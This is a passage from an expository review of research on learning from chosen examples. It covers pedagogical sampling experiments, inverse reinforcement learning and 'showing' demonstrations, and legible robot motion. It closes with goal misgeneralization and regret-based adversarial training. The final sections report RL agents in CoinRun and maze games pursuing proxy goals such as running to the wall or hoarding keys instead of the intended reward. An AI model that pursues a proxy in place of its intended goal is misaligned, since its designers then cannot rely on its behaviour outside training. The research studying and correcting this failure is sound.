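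In the experiment, 73 undergraduates played the full game in three groups, all without a real partner. The first group (18 people) taught and then learned. The second (26) looked at the rectangles without teaching, then learned from points they believed a teacher had chosen. The third (29) also looked at the rectangles first, then picked two points themselves and found out whether each was inside. The rectangles ranged from two-sixths to five-sixths of the board in width and height. Teachers clicked on the board to place points, which appeared as green circles inside the rectangle and red crosses outside it. Learners drew the rectangle they thought was correct.

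The analysis focuses on trials with two examples. After adjusting for area, 87% of the teachers' positive examples were in the corners of the rectangle, whereas random sampling would have spread them evenly. For negative examples, the researchers divided the space between the rectangle and the edge of the board into three bands and again adjusted for area. They found 97% of the examples in the band nearest the rectangle, 3% in the middle band and none in the outer band.

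The learners' drawings largely matched these choices. When both points were positive, the two groups that believed a teacher had chosen the points drew rectangles with the points in the corners, and the third group did not. Unlike the third group, they also drew their boundaries close to negative points.

The results fit the prediction less well when one point was positive and the other negative. People who had taught first still tended to put the positive point in a corner, but those who had not taught and the third group did the opposite. Believing that a teacher had chosen the points was therefore not always enough to produce the predicted inference. Shafto and colleagues suggest that people who have taught remember which examples suit which concept, so they don't have to work out the teacher's reasoning from scratch.

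A learner who trusts the teacher needs far fewer examples. Such a learner can make a strong guess at a rectangle from two points, while being certain without relying on the teacher's intentions takes six well-placed points, two inside and four outside. One weakness of the comparison between groups is that the third group chose its own points, so it differed from the others in what it saw as well as in what it believed about the source.

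### Line lengths and causal structures

The second experiment separates those two influences. It used a category called "widgets", made up of cards that each showed a line, with most lines close to an average length. First, 28 students each picked three of 27 cards to teach the category. Strong sampling predicts three medium lines, because those are the most common. The pedagogical model predicts one short, one medium and one long line, to show the centre and the range. Nearly half the students chose such a set.

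The researchers then showed three cards to each of 84 other people, who rated how likely nine new lines were to be widgets. Some saw sets that teachers had chosen and others saw random sets. Independently, half believed that a teacher had chosen their cards and half that the cards were random. Those who believed a teacher had chosen their cards generalised less broadly, whichever kind of set they saw. This is the paper's cleanest evidence that knowledge of the teacher matters in itself, because the researchers could change what people believed about the cards without changing the cards.

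In the third experiment, 86 undergraduates taught or learned how three variables affect one another. A teacher could turn on one variable twice, or two different variables once each, and the learner saw which others came on. The pairs of interventions that teachers chose correlated with the model's predictions at between 0.94 and 0.97 for the three structures tested. Learners also saw cases that fit more than one structure. If someone turns on variable 1 twice and all three variables come on both times, then either 1 causes both of the others (a common cause), or 1 causes 2 and 2 causes 3 (a chain). A teacher with the chain in mind would have turned on variable 2 the second time, to show that it affects 3. Learners who believed a teacher had chosen the interventions favoured the common cause, as the model predicts. Their preference was clearly stronger than the control group's if they had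 taught first, but the difference was just short of statistical significance if they had not.

Experiments with other materials support the idea that good examples depend on the learner. When people taught a boundary between shapes that were hard to tell apart, they avoided examples close to it, the reverse of what teachers did in the rectangle game. Shafto and colleagues reproduce this result with a model in which the learner sees imperfectly and might mistake which side of the boundary a nearby example is on.

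A learner can infer more from an action when the person chose it to achieve a goal, and more still when the person is teaching. Shafto, Goodman and Frank illustrate this in *Learning from others* with a box that has two buttons and a light. Bob, who knows how the box works, presses both buttons and the light comes on. From the physical evidence alone, it is equally likely that the light needs button A, button B, or both. If Bob only wants light, he has to press both buttons when both are necessary, but when one is enough he can press either that button alone or both. If he picks evenly among the options that work, the probability that both are necessary rises from 1/3 to 1/2. If he is teaching, the probability rises much further, because pressing both would be a confusing way to show that one button is enough.

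In their second example, Tim pulls a knob on a complicated toy, it squeaks, and he stops. If he pulled it because he likes the squeak, an observer learns nothing about what else the toy can do. If he is teaching, his stopping suggests that the toy does nothing else. That inference can mislead learners when the teacher has left something out.

### Later tests and extensions

The same logic applies to language. A listener who hears "Some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) shows that models of such inferences, machine teaching and pedagogical reasoning are variants of one calculation. They differ mainly in how many rounds of mutual reasoning they include and how sharply the choice favors the best option. Machine teaching amounts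 to a single round, in which the teacher anticipates the learner but not vice versa.

Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran a more demanding test of the teaching side in *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*. They asked 151 people to convey three short patterns of beads by making one necklace of ten beads in two colours. Suppose the patterns are 000, 11 and 001, where 0 and 1 stand for the colours. The necklace 0001100011 contains all three, but it also fits 46 wrong sets of patterns, while 0000000111 fits only 13. The pedagogical model, which favours necklaces that fit fewer wrong sets, described people's choices much better than strong sampling did. It also explained why people made simpler necklaces than chance would produce, since simple necklaces tend to fit fewer wrong sets.

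People's necklaces were even simpler than the model's. When 295 new participants tried to identify the patterns, they found the most in necklaces made by people, fewer in the model's, and the fewest in randomly chosen ones. When they had to make new necklaces with the same patterns, only the human examples helped more than random ones. Human examples may have worked better partly because people tended to lay out the patterns one after another from the left, as if they expected learners to read the necklace like a line of text. Adding this tendency to the model improved its fit.

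This experiment offers less support for the theory's account of learners. Participants recovered about one pattern in three, slightly fewer than a simulated learner that assumed strong sampling. In 30% of trials they reported patterns that did not fit the necklace. The teachers' careful choices helped participants, but there is little sign that reasoning about why a teacher would make that necklace helped them further.

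Language models can also act as teachers. Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, gave them a map of linked points, each worth a certain reward, and the route a learner had taken through it. The learner knew only some of the links, and the model had to reveal one more so that the learner could find a better route. An ideal Bayesian teacher best described the choices of most of the language models. Such a teacher infers from the route which links the learner probably doesn't know and reveals the most useful one. Human teachers varied more, and some relied on shortcuts such as pointing to the largest rewards.

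The fit does not establish that the language models reason like the ideal teacher. People taught better when they first marked three links that the learner might not know, even after the exercise stopped. The language models marked sensible links when asked, but doing so did not reliably improve their teaching and sometimes made it worse.

Frank (2017) argues that chosen examples are most effective when the learner knows they were chosen, and therefore proposes designing machine learners to assume that their examples come from a helpful teacher. Whether machines need that knowledge or merely benefit from it is a separate question.

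### What teacher and learner must share

The two equations usually have more than one solution. Suppose that a teacher can show only 2 or 18, and the hypotheses are "even numbers" and "numbers below a thousand". Both numbers fit both hypotheses, but the teacher could show 2 with probability p when the hypothesis is "even numbers" and with probability 1 − p when it is "numbers below a thousand". With equal priors, a learner who knows this habit and sees 2 will believe "even numbers" with probability p. A teacher with sharpness 1 who anticipates that belief will keep showing 2 with probability p for "even numbers", so every value of p is a solution. At 1/2, the examples convey nothing, and at 0 or 1 they form a perfect code unrelated to the numbers' properties.

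*Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference* (2018) shows that each starting table of likelihoods leads to only one solution. Random sampling treats 2 and 18 alike, so starting from it keeps p at 1/2 and prevents an arbitrary code. This serves the same purpose as the rule against collusion in the theory of the teaching dimension. But teacher and learner must start from the same assumption about how an unhelpful source would behave.

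Wang and colleagues prove that small differences in shared assumptions normally do little harm. In simulations where they altered 3% of the entries in one side's table, communication also worked better when both sides reasoned to the end than when they stopped after one round. But greater sharpness magnifies disagreements. Suppose the teacher's starting table leans slightly towards 2 for "even numbers", with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the learner's leans equally far the other way. At sharpness 1, the learner gives the intended hypothesis a probability of 48% on average, about the same as guessing. At sharpness 10, in Wang and colleagues' version of the model, the average is about 3%, because each side follows its own code with near certainty and the codes are opposite.

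The result also depends on the learner's priors. In the worked case with {a} and {a, b}, the learner's belief in {a} tended to 1 because the two hypotheses had equal priors. If the learner's prior for {a} is 1/4, seeing a raises it to 2/5 under strong sampling, and mutual reasoning can never raise it above 1/2. A teacher who wrongly assumes equal priors will therefore expect the example to make the learner nearly certain, when it actually leaves the learner undecided.

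A difference between the hypotheses that the teacher and learner consider can do more damage. Suppose the teacher means {a, b} and thinks the only rival is {a}. The teacher will choose b as the example, because it rules out {a}. But if the learner is also considering {b} and starts with equal priors, the learner will believe {b} with probability 2/3 after any number of rounds. The teacher has followed the equations correctly and has no reason to suspect a misunderstanding. Santos and Jara-Ettinger describe something similar in a simple task with real teachers. Adults gave good examples and were confident that they had taught well, but they failed to get the concept across because they left some of the learner's hypotheses unaddressed.

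Recent work addresses such mismatches by letting the learner give the teacher feedback. *A Computational Model of Teacher-Student Co-Adaptation* (2025) describes a teacher whose groups of students can observe different features of a concept. The students ask about features the teacher may have overlooked, and the teacher uses their feedback to estimate what each group can observe.

The learner can also track what the teacher believes about it. In *What Do You Think I Think?* (2026), such a learner detected people's mistaken beliefs about what it had understood and gave them feedback accordingly. People then taught it more informatively and found its feedback more useful, though they did not become more confident in their teaching. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) treats giving feedback as a teaching problem. The learner chooses the pair of demonstrations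 that best conveys its current belief, just as the teacher chooses pairs to correct that belief.

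## Showing versus doing when a goal is taught by demonstration

An example can also be an action. Someone who wants a robot to clear a table can clear one while the robot watches, and the robot must then work out what the person was trying to achieve. The standard formal treatment of this problem is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in which the learner observes actions and infers which reward the demonstrator is pursuing. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, where the learner receives rewards and works out how to act. In IRL, the hypotheses are reward functions, which assign a number to each situation, and each example is a path through situations.

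Most inverse reinforcement learning methods assume that the demonstrator is just doing the task, which means performing it efficiently. Ho and colleagues contrast this with showing, which means performing it so that an observer learns its goal. A cook making chicken for dinner washes her hands after touching the raw meat. If she is teaching a beginner, she may make sure the beginner sees her wash them thoroughly, to signal that raw meat must not touch the other ingredients.

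### Why efficient behaviour fits many rewards

Behaviour that is optimal for one reward function is also optimal for infinitely many others, as Brown and Niekum (2018) explain in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Doubling every reward doesn't change which actions are best, and if every reward is zero, all actions are equally good. Efficient behaviour also reveals only the preferences that affected the demonstrator's choices. If a driver takes the shortest road home and no road nearby is flooded, her route doesn't show how much she minds driving through floods.

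Many IRL methods assume a demonstrator who is rational but makes some mistakes, and makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. In the Boltzmann model, the probability of taking action a in situation s under the reward function R is

P_doing(a|s, R) ∝ exp(Q(s, a)/λ).

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the demonstrator can expect from taking action a in state s and then acting optimally, and λ sets the amount of noise. If two actions are worth 10 and 9, a demonstrator with λ at 1 picks the better one 73% of the time. With λ at 0.1 the demonstrator almost always picks it, and with λ at 10 the demonstrator picks it only 52% of the time. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its actions.

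Allowing for noise removes some of the ambiguity. If every reward were zero, a Boltzmann demonstrator would move at random, and with four moves available at each step, any particular sequence of ten moves would have about a one in a million chance. An observer who sees someone walk straight to a door can therefore almost rule out the zero reward. But allowing for noise doesn't help with the flooded roads, because the driver's options have the same values whether she minds floods or not.

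### Doing, observing and showing

The model of Ho and colleagues has three steps, each built on the one before. The first step takes a list of candidate rewards and uses the Boltzmann formula to calculate P_doing(j|R), the probability that someone merely doing the task would take path j under reward R.

The second step describes an observer who sees a path and infers the reward by Bayes' rule. All rewards start out equally probable, so

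P_observing(R|j) = P_doing(j|R) / Σ P_doing(j|R′),

where the sum runs over all the candidate rewards R′. This is ordinary IRL.

The third step describes a demonstrator who anticipates that inference and favours paths that lead the observer to the right reward:

P_showing(j|R) ∝ P_observing(R|j)^α.

This is the teacher's equation from pedagogical sampling, with a path in place of an example. But the observer in this model still believes that the demonstrator is only doing the task, so the demonstrator is teaching a literal learner.

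Ho and colleagues use a grid three squares wide and two high to prove that showing can favour one of two equally short paths. The start is in the middle of the bottom row, and the two possible goals, X and Y, are in the top corners. Going left then up reaches X in two steps, as does going up then left.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the demonstrator can try to move in any of four directions from every square, and stays where it is if it moves into a wall. Suppose also that any move that brings it closer to its goal is nine times as likely as any move that doesn't. If the goal is X, the first step of either path has probability 9/20 and the second has probability 9/12. If the goal is Y, moving up first still has probability 9/20, but moving left first has probability 1/20, and the last step into X has probability 1/12 on either path.

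| Path to X | Probability if the goal is X | Probability if the goal is Y | Observer's belief in X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then up | 81/240 | 1/240 | 98.8% |
| Up, then left | 81/240 | 9/240 | 90% |

Someone who only wants to reach X has no reason to prefer going left first over going up first. But going up first is also a sensible way to start towards Y, so an observer learns less from it. A demonstrator who is showing the goal will therefore go left first more often, by an amount that depends on the sharpness α. When α is 1 and the demonstrator chooses among the four shortest paths to the two goals, it goes left first 49% of the time and up then left 45% of the time. It ends at the wrong goal the other 6% of the time, because a sharpness of 1 leaves some chance of choosing a poor demonstration. When α is 10, it goes left first 72% of the time and up then left 28% of the time.

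The proof works for any numbers that make the outer path at least as probable as the inner one when the goal is X, and less probable when the goal is Y.

The model also predicts that if extra steps carry almost no penalty, a demonstrator may go back and repeat a move that strongly signals the goal, as long as the way back doesn't signal a different goal. Someone who was only doing the task would have no reason to loop like this.

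### Two experiments with people

Ho and colleagues recruited 60 people online for their first experiment and excluded one because of missing data. Participants moved around a grid with three possible goals. They first practised finding the reward without being told where it was. The researchers then divided them into two groups and told them at each round where the reward was. People in the doing group earned a bonus for reaching the right goals. In the showing group, the bonus depended on how well a partner did. The partner had seen the participant's paths but didn't know where the reward was.

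One goal could be reached by going right and then up, or up and then right. Going right first also fits a goal in the lower right corner, so the model predicts that people who are showing will go up first. Another goal had a similar choice. Out of three opportunities per goal, people in the showing group took the more revealing path 1.82 times on average, and people in the doing group 1.05 times. Entering a goal identifies it, so neither group needed to take the more revealing path for an observer who would see the whole route.

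The model predicts no difference between the groups for the goal in the lower right corner, but people who were showing swerved in more rounds (an average of 0.83, against 0.26 for the other group). Ho and colleagues suggest that these people wanted to signal that they were heading directly for the corner, between the other two goals.

The second experiment used a reward that people could apply to a new grid. White tiles were always safe, a yellow tile ended the round and earned points, and orange, purple and cyan tiles were each either safe or dangerous. Dangerous tiles deducted two points, and safe ones deducted none. Participants learned about each of the eight possible combinations in practice rounds. The analysis includes 58 of the 60 people recruited. People in the showing group knew that someone else would watch their path and then use what they had learned on a different grid, and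 that this person's points would count towards their own bonus.

An efficient path to the yellow tile may touch only one or two colours, so the observer has to guess whether the others are safe. People who were showing took detours through several kinds of safe tile and stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for people who were doing the task. Many of these loops went back and forth between two safe colours. Even a demonstrator who sometimes made mistakes would rarely step on orange needlessly if it were dangerous, so each extra step on orange is more evidence that it is safe. Both groups won about the same number of points because the detours stayed on tiles that carried no penalty.

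The showing model fitted the showing group better than a model of ordinary planning did, even though the planning model could account for unusual paths with a higher noise level. The planning model fitted the doing group better.

Ho and colleagues then gave the recorded paths to a standard algorithm, maximum-likelihood IRL, which searches for the reward that makes the observed actions most probable. It recovered the true rewards more accurately from showing than from doing, whether people or the two models had produced the paths. The algorithm did not model teaching, so all of the gain came from the demonstrator.

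The researchers didn't allow the algorithm to assign a positive reward to any tile except the goal, which may have helped. Without that restriction, a literal learner could take someone's loops on an orange tile as a sign that orange tiles earn points.

### Legible robot motion

The same distinction matters when a robot is the demonstrator and a person is watching. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (2013), Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa separate two properties that roboticists had often treated as one. A predictable motion is what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and a legible motion lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently. If a robot reaches straight for one of two objects that stand close together, the motion is predictable, but for most of the way it could be aimed at either object. Curving away from the other object makes the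 target clear sooner, although an observer who knew the target wouldn't expect that path from a robot that was only fetching it.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, give the full model. The observer expects the robot to keep some cost low, such as the length of its path, and judges each goal G by how much progress the motion so far has made towards it:

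P(G|path so far) ∝ exp(V_G(start) − V_G(here)) × P(G),

where V_G is the cost of the cheapest path to G. Suppose that a straight reach has come 2 units closer to the target and 1.5 units closer to the other object. With equal priors, the observer gives the target a probability of 62%. If a curved reach has come only 1.8 units closer to the target but just 0.8 closer to the other object, the probability is 73%. The legibility score is the average of this probability over the whole motion, with more weight on the early part. When a planner maximises the score, the robot exaggerates its movement to one side, although nobody has programmed exaggeration into it.

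A study with 432 people compared predictable and legible motions by a simulated dot, a two-armed robot and a human. Viewers of the legible motions made correct guesses about the goal sooner. On a score that combines speed and accuracy, they averaged 6.75, against 5.73 for the predictable motions and 2.5 for random guessing. But the type of motion explained only about 2% of the variation in scores. For the two-armed robot, the straight path meant to be predictable was no more predictable than the curved, legible one. When the researchers asked five other people how they expected this robot to reach, each described a different movement. One expected it to move one joint at a time, and another expected it to grasp the bottle from above. The model depends on what observers regard as efficient, and they may not agree about an unfamiliar robot.

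Exaggeration can also go too far. With two goals, the legibility score keeps rising as the path swings further out, so Dragan and Srinivasa set a limit on the path's cost function. In a second experiment with the dot, legibility improved as the limit rose to 40, but not beyond. In a follow-up, 90 people watched the first half of a motion and guessed its goal. They were less confident at a limit of 320 than at 40, and more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither goal. The model didn't allow for that conclusion, because its only hypotheses were the two goals.

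### When acting optimally is a poor way to teach

In the colour experiment, the demonstrators gave up nothing by showing. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) prove in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that showing can be worthwhile even when the demonstrator does give something up. In their model, a human and a robot play a game in which both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. In ordinary IRL, a robot that watched someone make coffee might adopt the goal of having coffee itself. In this game, the robot's goal is always to serve the human, and it learns what the human wants in order to do so.

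The proof uses an example in which a woman's preference for paperclips over staples is a number θ between 0 and 1, and p paperclips and q staples are worth θp + (1 − θ)q to her. She makes two items while a robot watches. The robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1, so if she ignores the robot, she makes two staples. A robot that expects efficient behaviour concludes that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she had made one of each, the robot would have concluded that she was indifferent and made 50 of each, which are worth 50. She would have lost 0.02 on her own items and gained 4.1 on the robot's.

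Making one of each gives a total value of 51, counting both her items and the robot's. Making two staples gives 92(1 − θ), which is less than 51 if θ is above 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, making one of each beats making two paperclips if θ is below 51/92, or about 0.554. Making one of each is therefore best if θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554, whereas a demonstrator who acts optimally in isolation would do so only if θ were exactly 0.5.

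The theorem establishes that such games exist, and the example shows that the robot must have a use for the extra information. If it could only make 90 of one kind, it would only need to know which kind she preferred, which it could already learn from efficient behaviour.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested a more general method in simulation. A demonstrator moved around a grid while a robot watched, and the robot then had to act from a random starting point. The reward depended on distance from several landmarks. An efficient demonstrator went straight to the place with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned where that place was and little else. The instructive demonstrator instead chose its path τ to maximise

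φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

Here φ(τ) lists how much of each reward-related feature the path contains, θ is now the weights on those features, and φ_θ is the average feature amounts the robot would expect from someone with those weights. The first term is the reward the demonstrator collects, the second is a penalty for misleading the robot, and η sets the balance between them. In the pictured example, the instructive path visited both areas of high reward. Over 500 random rewards, the robot did better after instructive demonstrations on all three measures, including how much reward it lost by not knowing the true weights.

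A further test varied how rational the robot expected its demonstrator to be. The robot lost the least reward when it expected an intermediate amount of noise. If it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing from the demonstration. If it expected perfect behaviour, many rewards had the same optimal path, and the demonstrator had no way to signal which was right.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to demonstrate in ways that help the robot learn. The evidence on whether people do this is mixed. Participants in experiments by Ho and colleagues did so when their bonus depended on it. But in the experiment reported in *Show or Tell?* (2020), most people who taught a game by demonstration played it as well as they could, and their scores did not differ significantly from those of people playing alone. A possible reason, given in the survey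 *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), is that acting near-optimally may be easier than teaching well, which requires thinking about how the robot learns as well as about the task.

### Choosing demonstrations by the constraints they impose

A machine that knows the reward can take over the work of choosing. Brown and Niekum assume that the reward of a situation is a weighted sum of its features, such as the colour of a square, so that learning the reward means learning the weights w. Let μ(s, a) be the expected total of each feature after taking action a in situation s and acting optimally from then on, with later steps counting for less. If a demonstrator who makes no errors chooses a, then a must be at least as good as every alternative b:

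w·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0.

Each of these constraints rules out all the reward weights on one side of a flat boundary. The weights that satisfy every constraint from an optimal policy form its behavioural equivalence class, the set of all rewards that make the policy optimal.

A grid with two rows of three squares shows how much one demonstration can differ from another. The exit is at the top left, the middle square of the top row is grey, and the other squares are white. Let w₀ be the reward for a white square and w₁ the reward for a grey one, and let each reward count for 0.9 times as much with every step of delay. From the top right, the demonstrator could reach the exit in two steps through the grey square, but goes around it in four. This makes sense only if w₀ is no greater than zero and

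w₁ ≤ (1 + 0.9² + 0.9³)w₀ = 2.539w₀.

If each white square costs 1, the grey square must therefore cost at least 2.539.

A demonstration from the bottom right is also optimal but much less informative. The demonstrator goes along the bottom row and up to the exit, but could have gone through the grey square in the same number of steps. The path therefore shows only that grey is no better than white, and the two could be equally good. A learner that concluded they were equally good would have no reason to avoid the grey square if it started at the top right.

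Choosing demonstrations is then another set-cover problem, in which each demonstration covers some of the constraints that define the equivalence class. Brown and Niekum's method first computes the optimal policy and its constraints, and removes any constraints that the others imply. It then generates a demonstration from each possible starting point and repeatedly picks the one that covers the most constraints not yet covered.

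Brown and Niekum compared their method with one from 2012 by Cakmak and Lopes, which picks demonstrations that shrink the volume of the remaining reward weights as much as possible. Volume can be misleading when two actions are equally good. If the teacher demonstrates both, each must be at least as good as the other, so the remaining weights lie on a flat surface. That surface has zero volume, so the method stops, even though the surface may still contain many different rewards. On 20 random grids with eight features, the older method stopped after 5 to 8 demonstrated actions on average, depending on how precisely it estimated volume. The learner then chose the wrong action in 19% to 31% of situations. Brown and Niekum's method used 17 actions and reduced the errors to 0.7%. It took about a second, while the older method took between 9 minutes and almost 3 hours.

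Finding the smallest set of demonstrations is also hard for learners that copy actions without inferring a reward. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (2023) proves this for one simple kind of imitator. It also shows that choosing demonstrations greedily requires at most a multiple of the smallest number, and that this multiple grows only with the logarithm of the number of available actions.

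The teacher in Brown and Niekum's method always acts optimally. It chooses where a demonstration starts, but it never swerves or loops as the people in the experiments did. It also picks all its demonstrations in advance. *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues, 2019) describes a teacher that observes the learner's current behaviour before each demonstration, as a driving instructor might demonstrate parking after seeing that a student can't park. One version of this teacher is given the learner's exact rule for updating its reward estimate, and picks the demonstration that will move the estimate closest to a target. If suitable demonstrations are always available, the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy required. In a driving simulator, a second version that had only a rough estimate of the learner's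 behaviour did almost as well, and both taught much faster than a teacher that picked demonstrations at random.

All these methods also assume that the learner can represent the features that matter. If a robot can't tell grey squares from white ones, no choice of path will teach it to avoid the grey ones. In *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) measure how badly a policy can perform when it looks optimal to a learner that is missing some features. Their teacher reduces this risk by giving the learner new features as well as demonstrations.

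### Several environments and several kinds of feedback

Brown and Niekum aim to teach behaviour in one environment, so any reward in the equivalence class is good enough, apart from one that is the same everywhere. In another environment, the differences between these rewards can matter. In the grid with the grey square, the best demonstration is consistent with a penalty of 3 for the grey square and with a penalty of 100. Suppose that in another building the way round the grey square is four steps longer than the direct route, instead of two. The detour is then worthwhile only if the penalty for grey is at least 3.79 times the penalty for white. A robot that had inferred a penalty of 3 would go straight through, while one that had inferred 100 would go round.

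*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends the set-cover approach to several environments and four kinds of feedback. Besides demonstrating, the teacher can say which of two paths is better, correct a path the robot has taken, or stop the robot partway. If the teacher makes no errors, all four produce constraints of the same form, w·(Φ⁺ − Φ⁻) ≥ 0, where Φ⁺ and Φ⁻ are the feature totals of the better and the worse path.

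Which kind of feedback is most informative depends on how much the teacher can give. With five items of feedback in a small grid, demonstrations narrowed down the reward the most, because each one implies that the chosen path is at least as good as many alternatives, while a comparison gives only one constraint. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed it down the most, because they can rank any two paths, including two bad ones. Demonstrations show only that the best path from each starting point beats the others, so watching someone who always takes the safest route doesn't show which of two dangerous routes is worse.

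Even unlimited feedback of every kind can leave the reward ambiguous if it all comes from one environment. For example, if every route through a building passes through exactly one doorway, then without discounting, comparing routes can't show how much the robot should avoid doorways. The same robot might choose badly in another building where some routes have no doorways and others have three.

The general proof uses the set of possible differences between the feature totals of two paths in the first environment. If a second environment allows a difference that is not a linear combination of these, some direction u in the space of weights affects a comparison in the second environment but none in the first. Adding a multiple of u to the true weights w* gives a wrong reward that ranks every pair of paths in the first environment exactly as w* does. If the multiple is large enough, this reward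 ranks some pair in the second environment incorrectly. No example from the first environment separates the two rewards, so more feedback there cannot help.

This result doesn't always hold, although Larian and colleagues sometimes state it as if it held for every environment. In their own example of two small grids, feedback from the first leaves a strictly smaller set of possible rewards than feedback from the second. Teaching only in the second grid leaves an ambiguity that matters in the first, but teaching in the first is enough for both, so a single well-chosen environment can suffice.

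Their method first chooses a few environments that together can produce all the constraints available in the training environments, then feedback within them that covers those constraints. They tested it on two kinds of grid, one with lava and one without. Each kind had 50 layouts with the same reward, 10 of which were held back for testing. They compared the method with a teacher that gave the same amount of feedback but picked it at random across the training layouts. After chosen feedback, the robot lost no reward in the new layouts without lava and almost none in those with lava. It lost considerably more after random feedback.

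Variety of layouts alone doesn't explain this result. When both teachers gave demonstrations in the lava grids, the random demonstrations came from more layouts on average (7.1, compared with 5.5 for the chosen ones) but still covered only a small fraction of the constraints.

Random feedback was sometimes uninformative for the same reason that random examples can be. In the lava grids, two randomly chosen paths rarely differed in how much lava they touched, so comparing them seldom revealed anything about lava. The robot learned more from emergency stops, because they tended to occur just before it entered the lava. But the method that did best required the true reward in numerical form and an exact model of every training layout, which few real teachers have. It used these to calculate in advance which feedback would distinguish the true reward from the others.

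## The case for wide or adversarially chosen training situations

A teacher who calculates the best lessons needs to know the true reward and, usually, which mistakes the learner might make. Another approach is to skip this calculation and train the system in a wide range of situations. If the range is wide enough, pursuing a proxy goal will lower the system's reward in some of them, and training can then correct the mistake even if nobody foresaw it. The designers have to make sure that such situations come up often enough. They can sample at random from a wider range or use an adversary, a second program that searches for situations where the system does badly.

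### CoinRun, the mazes, and keys and chests

Early experiments on goal misgeneralization showed that training situations can vary a great deal without varying in the right way. Langosco and colleagues used Procgen, a collection of simple video games that generates a new level for each round so that agents can't succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. In one game, CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of the level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only thing that earns points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, while the rest of the level varied. The agents learned to handle new levels well, but when the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end.

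The researchers then trained other agents with the coin placed at random in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem, and larger shares reduced it further.

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and varied how far the coin could be from the end. When the coin appeared 80%, 90% or 100% of the way along the level, the agents learned to find coins anywhere. In this game, the levels that separated the coin from the end didn't have to cover the whole range of coin positions the agent would later face. The maze agent described earlier was harder to correct.

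In a second maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training data fitted "reach yellow things" and "reach diagonal lines" equally well, so neither choice contradicts it.

A third kind of maze contained keys and chests. Each key opened one chest, and the agent earned reward only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that grabbed every key did well. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the round trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

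One system can learn two proxies at once. The CoinRun agents had two parts, an actor that picks moves and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were high near the end wall whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor ran through it all 114 times it got there, even though the critic's estimate was highest just in front of the wall. The actor had apparently learned to go right, and the critic to assign high value to reaching the wall. To rule out both proxies by hand, a designer would have had to guess each of them.

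### Regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a way to find separating levels without guessing the proxy. To do this, they add a margin C to their definition of a separating level, so that some policy that is best for the proxy must fall more than C short of the best possible result for the intended goal. The definition says "some policy" because many policies can be equally good for the proxy. For example, if walls block off the top left corner of a maze, every policy is equally good at "go to the corner", whether it reaches the cheese or avoids it.

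An adversary can detect such levels by their regret, which is the gap between what a policy earns in a level and what the best policy would earn there:

G(π, level) = max over π′ of V(π′, level) − V(π, level).

Here V is the expected reward under the intended goal. For a mouse that always runs to the corner, and ignoring the small penalty for taking longer, three mazes compare as follows:

| Maze | Best possible reward | Reward for running to the corner | Regret |
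|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheese walled off elsewhere | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheese within reach elsewhere | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The mouse can learn about its mistake only in the maze where the cheese is elsewhere but within reach, which is also the only maze where its regret is above zero. An adversary that looked for low reward instead would not favor this maze over the one where the cheese is walled off.

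Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested adversaries of that kind and found that the adversaries stored many impossible mazes. In most runs on the corner task, the mouse couldn't reach the cheese in about 80% of the stored mazes, compared with about 18% of the ordinary training mazes. The resulting agents failed even when the cheese was in the corner, probably because they had rarely earned reward to learn from.

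### Why a proxy can survive one objective and not the other

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises expected value, the average reward over levels from a fixed distribution. As before, this training can leave in place a policy that follows the proxy if e, the share of training levels that separate the goals, is no greater than t, the amount by which training may fall short of the best achievable average. The first theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues shows that such a policy can fall more than d × C short of the best result in deployment if a share d of the levels there separates the goals by the margin C. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, e is 1%, t is 0.02, d is 90% and C is 0.5, the policy loses at most 0.01 on average in training but can lose more than 0.45 in deployment.

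The alternative objective, minimax expected regret, follows a rule for making decisions under uncertainty that Leonard Savage discussed in 1951. Training looks for the policy that does best when an adversary chooses the levels:

min over π of max over Λ of G(π, Λ),

where Λ is any distribution over the available levels and G(π, Λ) is the policy's average regret on it. An average can't exceed its largest term, so the adversary can do no better than to play the level with the highest regret every time. To do well on this objective, a policy must therefore have low regret in every level.

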